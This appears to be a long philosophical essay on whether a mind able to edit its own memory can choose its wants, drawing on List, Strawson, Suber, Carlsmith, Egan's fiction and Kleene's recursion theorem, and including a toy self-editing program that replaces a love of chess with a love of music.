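For a mind with write access, the natural boundary between the mind and what it acts on lies between the part that decides and the memory it edits. The mind can then love music if some sequence of commands to its memory would produce that love. If the boundary is drawn further in, the mind can do so only if it also knows which commands to send. But wants are hard to place on one side of the boundary. A love of chess, for example, is a state the mind could edit, and it also influences the decision whether to edit it, so it belongs on both sides.

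An incompatibilist will object that the mind has no choice because its own state fixes what it sends, and cutting the wires removes that link. The test therefore shows what another mind in the same position could bring about, not what this one could do. McCarthy has explained why a deterministic mind should treat both futures as options while it deliberates, but not why both were possible given its past.

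### States of mind and the particles beneath them

The German philosopher Christian List offers a way for both futures to be possible. He agrees with the incompatibilists that free will requires a real possibility of doing otherwise, and he rejects Moore's reading for the reason given above. But he argues that what is possible for an agent differs from what is physically possible, so more than one action may be possible for the agent even though determinism leaves only one physically possible future.

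His argument depends on how the micro-level, which describes particles, relates to the agent-level, which describes beliefs, wants and surroundings. The particles fix the state of mind, so two states of mind cannot differ unless the particles differ too. But many arrangements of particles can produce the same state of mind. Moving one electron in the chess lover's memory would normally change none of its beliefs or wants.

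Suppose that two micro-states, *a* and *a\**, both give rise to a state of mind in which the chess lover is undecided. Suppose also that the two histories match at every earlier moment in what the mind believed, wanted and saw. They then continue as follows:

| | Micro-state at noon | State of mind at noon | Micro-state at one o'clock | What the mind has done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History 1 | *a* | Undecided | *b* | Made the edit, and now loves music |
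| History 2 | *a\** | Undecided | *b\** | Kept its love of chess |

At the level of particles, *a* can lead only to *b*, and *a\** only to *b\**. But someone who knew only the mind's beliefs, wants and surroundings up to noon could not rule out either outcome.

List defines a history as a function that gives the state of the world at each time. A set of possible histories is deterministic if any two that are identical up to some time stay identical afterwards. He translates each physical history into an agent-level history by replacing every micro-state with the state of mind and surroundings it gives rise to. The agent-level histories can branch even if the physical ones never do. An action is possible for an agent at a time if it occurs in at least one agent-level history that is identical to the actual one up to that time. In the example, both the edit and the decision to keep chess pass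 this test.

This proves that the two levels can differ in this way, but not that the agent level is the right one to use. List starts his case for using it from the principle that the best scientific theory of a domain is the best guide to what exists in it. The best theories of human action are refined versions of decision theory, which describe an agent as choosing from a set of options. Adding or removing an option that nobody takes can still change what these theories predict people will do.

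List also appeals to how people ordinarily use the word "can". The linguist Angelika Kratzer argued that "can" always means "can, in view of something". A traveller can fly from London to Paris in view of the transport available, but she may not be able to in view of the price. List takes the claim that Brutus could have chosen not to murder Caesar to mean that Brutus could have done so in view of his capacities as an agent, not in view of the position of every particle up to that moment.

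*Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025) applies the argument to systems that run on deterministic algorithms. At the level of a computer's logic gates, only one outcome may be possible, while a description of the system's goals and beliefs leaves several actions open. List also requires that the agent's own intentions control what it does. For a mind editing its wants, this means that it would not make the edit without the intention, and that with the intention it would also make the edit in similar circumstances.

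McCarthy allowed even a chess program a little free will, because it considers alternative moves. List does not, because describing the program as a device that turns each position into a move explains it just as well. He would presumably say the same of the simple mind that counts its evenings without an opponent, since the rule explains everything it does. A mind that thinks about fugues and then edits itself has a better claim to free will, if any practical explanation of the edit has to include its beliefs and wants.

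### Did the past settle the matter anyway?

The obvious objection is that the mind was in only one of the two micro-states at noon, and in a deterministic world the past had fixed which one. If it was in *a\**, it was always going to keep chess, regardless of what a mind with the same thoughts but a different arrangement of particles would have done.

In *No Easy Compatibilism*, Cyr and Gilley (2025) develop this objection with a video game. A player reaches a point from which two outcomes seem possible. The game could be running either of two strings of code, and it looks the same on the screen with both. But each string leads to only one of the outcomes. A player who learned this would conclude that only one outcome had ever been available. The other seemed possible only because the player could not see the code. Cyr and Gilley think the same is true of List's agent-level possibilities,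 and that psychology and decision theory need only this kind of possibility, which reflects what someone knows.

List answers that the consequence argument rests on a confusion of levels, because it applies "no one has a choice about" to statements about physics. Cyr and Gilley reply that such statements make sense. Someone can have a choice about whether there is beer in the fridge, or about whether there is an electron in a particle collider, if pressing a button puts it there. List himself holds that the particles fix the state of mind, so if no one has a choice about the particles, it seems that no one has a choice about the state of mind either.

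They conclude that List's argument works only if some facts about the past or the laws do not limit what the mind can do. Some compatibilists openly accept this about the past, and think that an agent may be able to do something even though the past would have had to be different for it to happen. List's view looks like a modest version of theirs, since the past would have had to differ only in details that made no difference to anyone's thoughts. But he would still have to explain why those details do not limit what the mind can do. Kratzer's account of "can" gives him part of the explanation, though an incompatibilist could reply that people ignore particles only because they know so little about them.

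Several other philosophers have reached similar conclusions. In *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, Gebharter (2019) builds a simple probabilistic model from assumptions that List accepts, and in this model physical determinism does make it impossible for the agent to do otherwise. In *On the Foundations of the Problem of Free Will*, Galeazzi and Rendsvig find List's model consistent but do not think it establishes the philosophical conclusion he wants. *Supervenient fixity and agential possibilities* (2024) defends a modified version of List's position, but as a form of classical compatibilism, whereas List had presented it as a kind of libertarianism.

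List's supporters can at least deny that the agent level only reflects ignorance of physical detail. *Dynamic and stochastic systems as a framework for metaphysics* (2015), which generalises his model, allows for agent-level patterns that are absent at the physical level and are not just illusions caused by missing detail. A complete list of particle positions would not by itself show that chess lovers look for opponents. But even if such patterns are real, it does not follow that both of the mind's options are possible.

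*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) also gives the agent level its own laws, but it defends "agent determinism", on which the agent itself determines how its actions begin. List wants the agent level to leave several actions open, while on this proposal the agent settles which one happens. The paper acknowledges that earlier work by the same researchers left it unclear how an agent could have independent laws without violating the laws of physics. A mind with its own laws would still need all its particles to obey physical laws.

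Full read access causes a further problem for List. Suppose that *a* and *a\** differ only in one memory cell, which none of the mind's beliefs or wants depend on. An ordinary person could never find out what such a cell contained, but this mind can look. Once it has looked, its state of mind includes a belief about the cell. The two histories now differ at the agent level too, so they no longer show that one state of mind can lead to both outcomes.

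The mind could leave most of its cells unread, and reading them might not tell it what it will decide. But List accepts that determinism at the level of psychology would take away free will in his sense. He thinks such determinism is unlikely in people, because known influences such as genes and upbringing explain only part of the differences in their behaviour. A deterministic program that keeps track of all its own states would come much closer to psychological determinism. List's reply may therefore be weakest for minds with the most control over their own states.

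### Would chance help?

Libertarians about free will believe that people choose freely and that this requires determinism to be false. They can accept the consequence argument as it stands. In their view, the power to edit oneself does not add any ability to do otherwise, because in a deterministic world the edits are fixed too. In the simple mind described earlier, (chess, 3) leads only to (music, 0). The mind would have a real alternative only if the rule were changed so that some states had more than one possible successor.

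Suppose that (chess, 3) now leads to (music, 0) with a probability of 60% and back to (chess, 0) with a probability of 40%. If the world contains real chance, a mind with write access could introduce this randomness itself by making its decision depend on whether a radioactive atom decays in the next minute. The past and the laws of nature would then allow either outcome.

But the mind would not have gained any control. If it had good reasons to prefer music, it would now fail to act on them four times in ten. *Mind, Matter, and Freedom in Quantum Mechanics and the de Broglie-Bohm Theory* (2025) similarly argues that it would not help with free will if an author had a 40% chance of typing the sentence on the page and a 60% chance of typing another. McCarthy also thinks it makes no difference whether a system is probabilistic, quantum-mechanical or chaotic.

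The philosopher Robert Kane suggests that an agent's reasons cause its choices without making them certain. This is a better proposal than a device that ignores the mind's reasons. The mind's interest in fugues might give the edit a 60% chance, and its attachment to chess might give the alternative a 40% chance. Either way, the mind would act for a reason of its own, which is more like choosing than waiting for an atom to decay. But it would have had the same reasons in both cases, so they cannot explain why it made the edit instead of keeping chess. The reasons also have causes of their own, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, so the mind is still not the first cause of its choice.

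Other libertarians hold that the agent is the first cause. If Joe throws a rock through a window, the throw breaks the window and Joe's choice causes the throw, but Joe himself, not any earlier event, causes the choice. Many philosophers doubt that this makes sense, because causes seem to be events or states, not things or people. Others argue that even if it makes sense, it would not explain how an undetermined choice comes under Joe's control. The chess lover's thoughts would still not explain why it caused one choice and not the other.

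List faces a version of this problem too. If the mind's whole psychological history is consistent with both outcomes, the one that occurs might seem a fluke. List replies that an action can be possible for an agent without being rational for it. He thinks Luther could have taken back his criticism, but not while standing by his values. Similarly, a chess lover with every reason to keep loving chess might be able to make the edit, but not wholeheartedly.

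This works when the mind's reasons clearly favour one side, although it then has no good reason to make the alternative edit. When the reasons are evenly balanced, its state of mind does not explain why it chose music, and in the example with *a* and *a\** the difference could be a single electron. The mind's intention still controls the edit, as List requires, but which intention it forms depends on a detail it has no view about.

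The physicist David Deutsch has remarked that people create things which the laws of physics and the initial conditions do not explain. A self-editing mind might give itself a want that nobody has ever had, perhaps for a kind of music that does not yet exist. Physics could still fix that want, because facts can fix an outcome without explaining it. The state of the early universe might entail every note of a new piece of music, but someone who wanted to know why the theme returns in a minor key would learn more by asking the composer. Deutsch's remark therefore supports List's view that people need the agent level to explain actions. It does not show that the composer could have written something else given the same past, which libertarians need to show.

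### Choosing wants and choosing anything else

In the consequence argument, P can be any true statement about what an agent does, such as that the mind replaces chess with music, that it keeps chess, that it moves a pawn, or that Schopenhauer's man goes home to his wife after work. If the argument is sound, no one in a deterministic world has a choice about any of these.

This makes the first answer a poor defence of the saying that a person can do what he wills but cannot will what he wills. The saying depends on a difference between actions and wants, but determinism applies equally to both. An edit is an action, so if one of the compatibilist replies shows that Schopenhauer's man chooses to go home, it should also show that the mind chooses to make an edit. Compatibilism is also widely held; List cites a recent survey in which almost 60% of professional philosophers described themselves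 as compatibilists.

Someone who thinks that people choose their actions but not their wants therefore needs a reason other than determinism. One practical reason is that humans lack write access to their wants. For a mind that has this access, a reason is Hieronymi's point that producing an attitude in oneself is different from making up one's mind about its object. Strawson's regress is a further reason, and it applies whether or not the world is deterministic.

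Determinism also does not limit which wants the mind could have. One deterministic rule could turn a chess lover into a music lover after three evenings without an opponent, while another could keep it devoted to chess forever. A decision to love music can still produce that love if determinism is true. At most, determinism threatens the further claim that the mind could have decided differently with exactly the same past.

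## What would the mind use to decide which wants to have?

Suppose the chess lover really could decide either way, and that whatever it decides will take effect. It still has to decide, and its reasons will come from wants it already has. This is where the regress in Galen Strawson's Basic Argument begins.

### The Basic Argument

Strawson (1994), in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, sets the argument out in ten numbered steps. He is writing about responsibility for actions in general. For a mind that edits its own wants, the steps become:

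1. The edits that matter are those the mind makes for a reason, not accidents or reflexes.
2. When the mind makes an edit for a reason, what it does depends on what it is like mentally.
3. So to be truly responsible for the edit, it must be truly responsible for what it is like mentally, at least in some respects.
4. For that, it must have consciously chosen to be that way and succeeded in making itself so.
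5. But it can make a reasoned choice about what to be like only if it already has some principles of choice, P1, such as preferences, values and ideals.
6. So it must also be truly responsible for having P1.
7. For that, it must have chosen P1 in a conscious and reasoned way.
8. To do so, it must already have had other principles of choice, P2.
9. And so on. To determine its own wants completely, the mind would have to finish an infinite series of choices.
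10. Nothing can do this, so no mind is truly responsible for what it wants.

Suppose the mind chooses to want music because it is curious. It gave itself that curiosity last year because it disliked being bored, as it has since its designers first switched it on. If it had also given itself the dislike of boredom, it would have needed an earlier want as a reason for doing so.

Strawson uses the story of heaven and hell to explain what he means by "truly" responsible. People are truly responsible for what they do if it at least makes sense to suppose that eternal torment or bliss could be a just punishment or reward for it. One need not believe in either to understand the idea. If a mind were truly responsible for its love of music, it would deserve all the credit for it, and none would be due to its makers or to luck. Strawson does not deny that people can change themselves, although he suspects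 that North Americans exaggerate how much they can and that Europeans perhaps underestimate it.

The infinite series may be a problem even for a mind that has always existed. Such a mind could have chosen each of its principles using an earlier one, but Klemick, in *Two Sorts of Self-Creation*, finds it unclear whether it would control its will or be controlled by it. At every stage, its existing principles would have led it to the next ones, and it would never have chosen the series as a whole.

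### Could anything stop the regress?

If the mind got a principle by chance, the regress would stop there, because there would be no earlier reason for it. But the mind would not have chosen that principle either. Strawson makes this reply to Robert Kane, who thinks that people make themselves through hard choices, such as those between duty and temptation, when the outcome of their effort is not determined. Strawson asks why a man is not merely lucky if his efforts improve his character partly by chance.

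The chooser might instead be separate from its wants, a self that stands apart from its character and motives, considers them, and then decides. In a self-editing mind, this could be an actual component that reads all the wants and issues the edits but contains no wants. Strawson objects that such a self would still decide as it does either because of what it is like or by chance. If the component picks music whenever curiosity outweighs habit, it is following a principle of choice that it did not choose.

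Complete write access looks more promising, because the mind could inspect that rule and change it too. In a footnote to his later paper *The Bounds of Freedom*, Strawson mentions a limiting case of making oneself, in which someone who could change their nature simply endorses the one they already have. A mind with write access is always in this position, since it could have deleted any want it still has. But it endorses its love of chess by its existing standards, and with other standards it might have endorsed a love of stamp collecting just as sincerely.

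Strawson argues in the same paper that when people try to change themselves, what they are already like explains which changes they aim at, what steps they take and how far they succeed. Write access lets the mind take better steps and succeed more fully, but it doesn't affect where the aim comes from.

In *Sliders* (2023), a short piece of philosophical fiction, people with brain implants can adjust their moods on a scale that only they can see. Someone whose mood is at 40 out of 100 might raise it to 60 and no further, because ecstasy would be embarrassing in public. That person is using the wish to avoid embarrassment to decide where to set the slider. If that wish had a slider too, the person would need some other want to decide where to set it.

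Even if the mind replaced all its wants in a single edit, it would have used its old wants to choose the new ones. Looking for wants that support each other would not settle the choice either, because more than one set passes that test. For example, a love of music and a curiosity that music satisfies support each other, and so do a love of chess and a dislike of novelty.

Harry Frankfurt thought that a person could end the series of higher-order wants without cutting it off arbitrarily, by committing herself decisively to one of her wants and so deciding that no further questions remain. Piper, in *The Problem of Rational Final Ends*, replies that she cannot simply decide this. If a want is suspect, or she has not examined it properly, questions about it remain however firmly she commits to it. A mind with write access could delete its doubts and would then feel wholly committed without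 having answered those questions.

### Piling up "want to"

The programmer and essayist Paul Graham reaches a similar conclusion with a simpler argument in *What You (Want to)\* Want* (2022). He says the problem has puzzled him since he was about nine, when he hoped to get out of trouble by arguing that he was not responsible for his actions.

He starts from the claim that you can do what you want but can't want what you want. This is wrong, because drug addicts sometimes make themselves stop wanting a drug, and people who want to like broccoli sometimes succeed. So he revises the claim to say that you can't want to want what you want. This isn't quite true either, since someone might decide to stop wanting to like classical music. But such cases are rarer, and they get rarer with each "want to" he adds, so the claim gets closer to being true, just as 0.999 gets closer to 1 when you add more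 9s. He thinks three or four "want to"s must be enough in practice.

His final version is that some statement of the form "you can't (want to)\* want what you want" is true. The asterisk comes from a notation programmers use to describe patterns in text, and means the words in brackets can occur any number of times, including zero. He is claiming that, for some number *n*, you do not control your *n*th-order wants.

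This is plausible for people, who find it hard to imagine a fifth-order want. It may be false for a mind with write access, which stores its higher-order wants in the same memory as the rest and can edit them just as easily. It would not need a sixth-order want to edit a fifth-order one. For example, it might delete all its fifth-order wants because thinking about them takes time it would rather spend on chess.

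The regress requires only that every reasoned edit rely on some want that the mind is not choosing in that edit, so it does not need Graham's claim. It does not follow that there is some particular want the mind can never edit, just as every meeting may need a chair without the same person having to chair them all.

### The stronger want presses the button

Suber argues that when a mind's wants conflict over an edit, write access does not favour its second-order wants. Write access lets a machine carry out those wants easily, without the long discipline that a human drinker needs, but it does not make a weak want any stronger.

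Suber calls a being "reform-minded" if its second-order wants are stronger than the first-order wants they oppose, and "reform-averse" if they are weaker. Imagine two versions of his drinking machine, one of each kind. Both wish they did not crave drink, and both can install the remedy by pressing a button. The reform-minded machine's wish is a little stronger than its craving, so it presses the button and the craving is gone.

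In the reform-averse machine, the craving is a little stronger. The machine may just ignore the button. But its wish to quit makes it feel guilty whenever it drinks, and it has write access, so it may strengthen the craving or delete the wish to quit. It can then drink without guilt, and it has lost the one want that might have led it to reform. Suber thinks such a machine makes itself less free, because it then has less to choose between and its deliberation has less effect.

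Suber concludes that self-modification favours the stronger want, whether that is a first-order want or a want about wants. It can also turn a small difference into a large one. The two machines begin with almost the same wants, but by the next day one has removed its craving and the other has removed its regrets. A human drinker who gives in tonight will still have her regrets tomorrow. Neither machine chose the small difference that determined which want it removed. Suber says that whether a machine is reform-minded depends on roughly the same things as it does for a human.

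### Does the strongest want always win?

Suber calls it nearly a tautology that nobody will do a thing while their desire to do it is weaker than their contrary desires. Philosophers call a version of this the Law of Desire. Sripada (2012) formulates it in *How is Willpower Possible?* as the claim that if a person most wants to do something and believes she is free to do it, she will do it if she does anything intentionally.

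The American philosopher Carl Ginet objected, in a passage that Klemick quotes, that we can be confident of such a law only if we make it true by definition, so that the "strongest" motive just means the one that prevails. If we measure strength another way, such as by how intensely a person feels a want, we would have to find out whether people always act on their strongest want. They probably don't, since someone can want whisky more intensely than anything else one evening and still not drink any.

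Suber says that a machine desires something when the net of all its conflicting tendencies, norms and criteria favours it, which is close to the definition Ginet complains about. On this definition, it is unsurprising that the machine does what it most desires. This makes Suber's conclusion safer but less informative, because we cannot use it to predict whether a machine with an intense craving and a quiet conviction will press the button.

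The law also makes willpower puzzling. In Sripada's example, Sally is on a diet when the dessert cart arrives with a key lime pie. If she most wants the pie, the law implies that she will eat it without even trying to resist. If she most wants to keep to her diet, she will do so without needing willpower. Philosophers have found several ways around this puzzle, and some of these suggest how a machine that is averse to changing its wants might still change them.

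Jeanette Kennett and Michael Smith suggest that self-control need not be deliberate. In their example, Frog and Toad are eating cookies when they find themselves thinking of the cookies as lumps of fat, and their appetite fades. A machine could have a similar habit of remembering hangovers whenever it starts to crave a drink, until its wish to quit becomes stronger than the craving.

Alfred Mele points out that two wants compete directly only when a person cannot satisfy both. Ian wants to go on watching golf on television more than he wants to paint his shed. But he can tell himself to get up while he is still watching, and once he does, he gets up. The drinking machine could try something similar by pressing the button for a remedy that takes effect the next morning. It could still have tonight's drink, so its desire for that drink gives it no reason not to press the button. Only a desire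 to keep drinking in the future would, and that desire might be much weaker.

Sripada argues that a weaker want can defeat a stronger one. In his view, the mind has a deliberative system of motives and an emotional one, and only the deliberative system can use willpower. Altehenger, in *Deliberative Agency, Self-Control, and the Divided Mind*, illustrates this with a dieter tempted by a donut. Wanting the donut may remain her strongest desire, but her deliberative system can block that desire without weakening it, and she then acts on her strongest deliberative desire.

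Whether or not human minds work like this, someone could build a machine in which only the deliberative system can edit its wants. The craving could still make the machine drink, but it could not delete the wish to quit or keep the machine from pressing the button. Suber's reform-averse machine would then reform. So his result holds only if every want has the same access to the editing tools.

A divided mind still faces the regress, though. The way its makers built it controls which wants have access to those tools, and the strongest of these wants still determines the choice. The philosopher Jay Wallace objects that the Law of Desire makes people bystanders to desires they merely find in themselves. Altehenger replies that deliberative desires help a person act on her own judgement, so acting on them is a real exercise of agency. That seems right about agency, but Strawson could still ask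 where the person got the standards behind her judgement.

### A self with nothing to go on

Some philosophers accept that nobody is the ultimate author of their own wants but deny that this is any loss. Daniel Dennett, whom Klemick quotes, says that if our ideal of freedom contradicts itself, "we should hardly feel bereft when we learn we cannot have it".

Strawson says that the ideal is central to how most people think about responsibility and justice, though he does not claim that it is possible. On his view, a theory that leaves it out is about something else. Klemick also grants that someone might sensibly wish for the impossible, and so asks what good it would do us to create ourselves.

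A self that had chosen all of its wants would have to start with none. It would then have no basis for preferring one option to another, and Klemick doubts that it could choose at all. Strawson agrees, saying in *The Bounds of Freedom* that someone without a prior mental nature could not have any intentions or preferences. He uses this to argue that self-creation is impossible, whereas Klemick uses it to argue that self-creation is not worth wanting.

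Suppose the chess lover deletes all its wants, including its curiosity and its dislike of boredom, so that it can choose new ones from scratch. It can still read and change all of its states, but it no longer has any reason to install a love of chess, music or anything else. Presumably it would do nothing and not be bothered by that.

Klemick then supposes that this bare self also has any reasons that hold for all rational agents, which may include moral reasons. It would still not know which career to follow or whom to marry. It could only calculate who would benefit most from its loyalty, which Klemick thinks is the wrong basis for marrying anyone. Such reasons would hardly help it choose between chess and music either, since morality presumably favours neither.

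Klemick replaces the bare self with a person whose wants and actions shape each other, neither coming first. A girl plays chess because she rather likes it, and she comes to love it because she plays. Strawson looks for the wants behind each action, but we can equally ask which actions led to a want. This fairly describes how adults come to care about things, but it does not make anyone the ultimate author of their wants, because everyone starts as a baby who did not choose to be hungry.

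How much this matters depends on what is at stake. A mind deciding between chess and music has little reason to regret that it did not create itself, since a mind that started from nothing could not decide. The replies are less comforting to someone who faces severe punishment for acting on wants they did not ultimately choose.

### Asking an ideal version of oneself

The mind needs some wants to choose by, but it might not trust the ones it has. It could instead ask what it would want if it knew all the facts and had thought everything through. On one theory of value, the answer determines what is valuable for the mind. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith found the theory attractive because it explains how people can be wrong about what to value. In one of his examples, Alfred wants his puppy to be happy and does not know that it is a robot without feelings.

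Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, argues that the theory cannot do all its supporters hope. A mind with enough computing power might actually create improved copies of itself and ask for their advice, but the copies might disagree. Two copies might learn the same facts in a different order and end up loving different things. Another might spend time in a machine that produces bliss and report that nothing else compares. The original would have to judge whether this copy had discovered something or become addicted, and further facts might not settle that.

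So the mind has to choose a way of idealising itself. Carlsmith considers three places where it could look for one:

- **The facts.** These can correct Alfred's mistake about the puppy, but they do not show how much weight to give to consistency, to strong feelings or to a cool head.
- **Its present attitudes.** The mind may be as divided about methods of reflection as it is about chess and music, and its favourite method could be a bad one.
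- **Its idealised attitudes.** To consult these, it must already have idealised itself in some way. Carlsmith compares this to using the best voting procedure to choose the best voting procedure.

The ideal self's approval of the method that produced it proves little, because brainwashing can also produce someone who approves of brainwashing. More checking does not clearly help either. Carlsmith imagines ten copies of himself who think for a thousand years, while another ten check each step for a thousand years. He then asks why not a hundred copies and a billion years, and says it feels like a game of naming the largest number.

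Carlsmith concludes that ideal selves can serve as advisers, but that a person must at some point decide which of them to listen to. This decision creates a standard instead of following one, and he admits that he has not worked out how it can avoid being arbitrary. Strawson would add that people decide as they do because of what they are already like. That is compatible with Carlsmith's point that the mind must still decide, even though it did not make itself.

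The advice may still be useful. Carlsmith thinks it would be a mistake to devote his life to eating as many bricks as possible, because hardly any of his plausible ideal selves would want that, whatever else they disagree about. Chess and music would probably both pass this test.

### Two characters who can change what they enjoy

The Australian writer Greg Egan has imagined people who face this decision. The narrator of his short story *Reasons To Be Cheerful* (1997) becomes almost constantly happy shortly after he turns twelve, because of a brain tumour. The treatment saves his life but destroys his ability to feel pleasure. Years later, doctors give him an artificial replacement for the lost part of his brain, modelled on the brains of four thousand dead men. At first he enjoys everything that any of these men would have enjoyed, so he likes almost all music and pictures. He then gets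 controls that let him set how much he enjoys each thing.

He cannot set them by asking what he enjoys, because what he enjoys depends on the settings. The four thousand men are no more help than Carlsmith's advisers, since they liked different things and combining their tastes left him liking everything. But he still has his memories, some idea of what an ordinary life is like and a wish to live one, and he can use these to decide. He comes to think that everyone has to make a life out of a similar inheritance, partly common to all people and partly chance, and that he has only had to face the details more starkly.

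This supports Klemick's view that a person needs something to choose by. It also shows why Dennett's reassurance may not feel like enough. When the narrator meets a woman he could love, how happy she makes him is another setting he can adjust. He has as much freedom as other people, but he can see how little the choice is based on, which most people never have to see.

In Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994), a character named Peer leaves such decisions to a program. Peer is a software copy of a human and can alter his own mind. He has set the program to give him a new passion at random intervals. At one point he has made over 160,000 table legs in a workshop and can imagine nothing more satisfying than reaching 200,000. Before that he was devoted to mathematics, and before that to writing comic operas.

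Peer chose to let a program pick his passions at random, but he did not choose to care about table legs. Presumably his principle of choice was his want to be absorbed in something for as long as he lived. As Strawson would expect, leaving the rest to chance did not make Peer any more the author of his passion for woodwork. He also did not escape Carlsmith's demand for a decision, because he had to decide to let the program choose.

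Klemick's account suggests that Peer may lack a way to make sense of his love of woodwork as part of his own history, because it did not grow out of anything he did or cared about before. This does not bother him while he is at the lathe. Farnell (2000), in *Attempting Immortality*, quotes another passage from the novel, about where the line runs between radical self-transformation and death. If enough of a person's wants change at once, it becomes doubtful that he has chosen them for himself and not for a successor.

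### Rebuilding the boat at sea

A mind that judges every edit by its present wants might seem unable to acquire a really new want. Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, develops this worry from Strawson's argument. If a person's new value follows from the values she already has, she has only worked out what she was already committed to. If it doesn't, it came to her by accident or from outside, so she did not give it to herself.

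Callard replies that people often start with an inkling of a value they do not yet understand. For example, a woman hears a concert and senses something valuable in the music. She takes a class, listens to the same pieces repeatedly, and sometimes pretends to enjoy them more than she does. She judges her progress by the standards of the listener she is trying to become, not by her current tastes. Her eventual love of music does not simply follow from her old values, but it is no accident, because she worked for it.

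Strawson could still ask why the woman at the concert had the inkling and why she acted on it. Callard allows that the woman's earlier desires may have caused the whole process, so Callard has not shown that anyone is the ultimate author of their wants. But her account shows how a mind can come to want something that its present wants do not imply. An edit may be a poor way to do this, because to install a love of music, the mind must already know what such a love consists of, and the woman does not know that yet.

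Philosophers often compare a developing self to a boat that its crew must rebuild at sea, an image from Otto Neurath. The sailors can replace any plank, but they need others to stand on while they do it. Callard points out that the new planks do not have to match the old ones, so a rowing boat could gradually become a warship, or even an aeroplane, without coming into port.

The chess lover can rebuild itself this way. It can ask whether its love of chess fits with its curiosity and its friendships and, if not, replace it with a love of music. Later it can ask whether its curiosity fits with its love of music. After enough edits, it may have none of the wants it began with, although it had a reason for every change. The regress rules out only that the mind chose every want in the series, including the ones it started with.

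Sometimes the mind's other wants will favour neither chess nor music. Reading its own states more closely will then only confirm that those wants are evenly balanced. It can toss a coin, keep chess because it already loves it, or go next door to hear the orchestra before deciding.

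## Can a mind that can run any program give itself any want?

A mind undecided between chess and music could also come to want something else, such as breeding orchids or counting the bricks in a wall. The second answer to whether it can choose its wants is that it can choose any of these, because it can run any program and rewrite any part of itself.

This answer relies on two results from the 1930s. Mathematicians proved that a single machine can do the work of any other computer, and that a program can work out its own complete text and then use it.

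### One machine that can imitate the others

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, compares digital computers to a human clerk who does calculations. The clerk follows a book of rules exactly, has as much paper as he needs, and gets a new book whenever he starts a new job. In the machine, a store of information replaces the paper. An executive unit performs simple operations such as adding two numbers, and a control makes sure the machine carries out its instructions in the right order.

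The book of rules also goes into the store, as numbers. In Turing's example, 6809430217 is the instruction to add the number in position 6809 to the number in position 4302 and put the result in position 4302. The last two digits, 17, stand for this kind of addition. Because an instruction is a number in the store, the machine can overwrite it like any other number, which gives a program write access to itself.

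Turing also describes a simple machine, a wheel that clicks round by a third of a turn every second. A lever can stop it, and a lamp lights up in one of its three positions. A short table describes the machine completely by listing what happens next for each position of the wheel and the lever. A digital computer with this table can work out what the wheel will do and switch its own lamp on and off in time with the wheel's. It can imitate any other machine that moves between a finite number of definite states, as long as it has the right table, enough memory and enough speed. Turing calls a computer with this ability universal. It can take on a new task with a new program, so nobody has to build a new machine for each one.

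### How a program can work out its own text

To edit itself deliberately, a program needs a description of itself, which it can usually get by reading its own instructions in the computer's memory. It is less obvious that a program could produce its own text without reading it there, because the text would seem to need a copy of itself inside it, which would need another copy, and so on without end.

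An English sentence can get around this problem:

> Write out the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write out the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows this instruction will reproduce it exactly, including the quotation marks. The instruction quotes only half of its own text, and the reader uses that half twice.

The American logician Stephen Kleene showed that programs can do the same. Moschovakis (2009), in *Kleene's amazing second recursion theorem*, traces the result to a six-page paper from 1938 about notation for ordinal numbers. *The Recursion Theorem* states it roughly as follows. For every program *p* there is a program *q\** such that, for every input *r*,

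*q\**(*r*) = *p*(*q\**, *r*)

Here *p* can be any program that takes two inputs, one of which is the text of a program. It might count the letters in that text or change a word. The theorem guarantees that some program *q\** does the same thing to its own text, without being given that text. If *p* would run forever, so would *q\**.

We can construct *q\** in four steps:

1. For any program *x*, let N(*x*) be the program "Run *x* on the text of *x*, and call the result *y*. Then run *p* on *y* and *r*."
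2. Turning *x* into N(*x*) only requires copying *x* into a template, so there is a program that does it. Call this program *d*. When *d* runs on the text of *x*, it produces N(*x*).
3. Run *d* on its own text. The result is N(*d*). Call this *q\**.
4. Now run *q\** on an input *r*. Since *q\** is N(*d*), it begins by running *d* on the text of *d*. We know from step 3 that this produces *q\**. It then runs *p* on *q\** and *r*, as the theorem requires.

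The program *q\** contains *d* and *p* and uses them to rebuild its own full text, so no text ever contains a complete copy of itself.

### A program that replaces chess with music

Here is a program that uses its own text to change what it wants:

```
1  wants = { chess: 9, crosswords: 4 }
2  me = my_own_text()
3  if chess is in wants and evenings_without_opponent >= 3:
4      new_me = me, with "chess" changed to "music" in line 1
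5      run new_me and stop
6  pursue the strongest want in wants
```

Line 1 is a table of wants and their strengths. Line 2 gets the program's own text, either by Kleene's method or by reading it from memory. On most evenings the condition in line 3 is false, so the program skips to line 6 and looks for a chess opponent.

After three evenings without one, the condition is true. The program makes a copy of itself in which line 1 reads { music: 9, crosswords: 4 }, starts the copy, and then stops itself. The copy has no entry for chess in its table, so it skips to line 6 and looks for a concert.

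The edit is slightly harder if line 2 uses Kleene's method. The program then contains its instructions twice, once to follow and once as material for rebuilding its text, and the edit has to change both copies. If it changes only the copy that the program follows, the new program will look for concerts, but line 2 will still give it the text of a chess lover. If it later edits itself again, it will start from that text and turn back into a chess lover.

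The word "music" is only an example. Line 4 could put any other word in the table, or replace the whole program with a different one.

### From any program to any want

We can now set out the second answer as an argument:

1. A mind, including its wants, is a computation.
2. A universal machine can run any computation.
3. If a universal machine can read and rewrite its own program, it can install any program in itself.
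4. So a mind that runs on such a machine can come to have any want that some program has.

The conclusion doesn't cover wants that no program could have. One example might be a disposition to applaud exactly the programs that never stop, because no program can pick out all of them without including some that do stop. But a mind could still want to identify them and keep trying to.

### Are wants computations?

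Turing lists falling in love and enjoying strawberries and cream among the things people said no machine would ever do. He thought someone might make a machine enjoy strawberries and cream, but that it would be idiotic to try. He believed people doubted machines could do such things mainly because the machines they had seen were built for one narrow purpose and had very little memory.

A more serious objection is that the brain changes continuously rather than jumping between definite states. A tiny difference in the size of a nerve impulse can have large effects, so a digital computer might never imitate a brain exactly. Turing accepts this but thinks the computer could still give the right sort of answer. For example, some continuous machines calculate π only approximately. A digital computer could imitate one by choosing at random between values such as 3.13, 3.14 and 3.15, with suitable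 probabilities. This kind of imitation is probably good enough for wants, because a simulated music lover who goes to a concert on Thursday still loves music even if the original would have gone on Friday.

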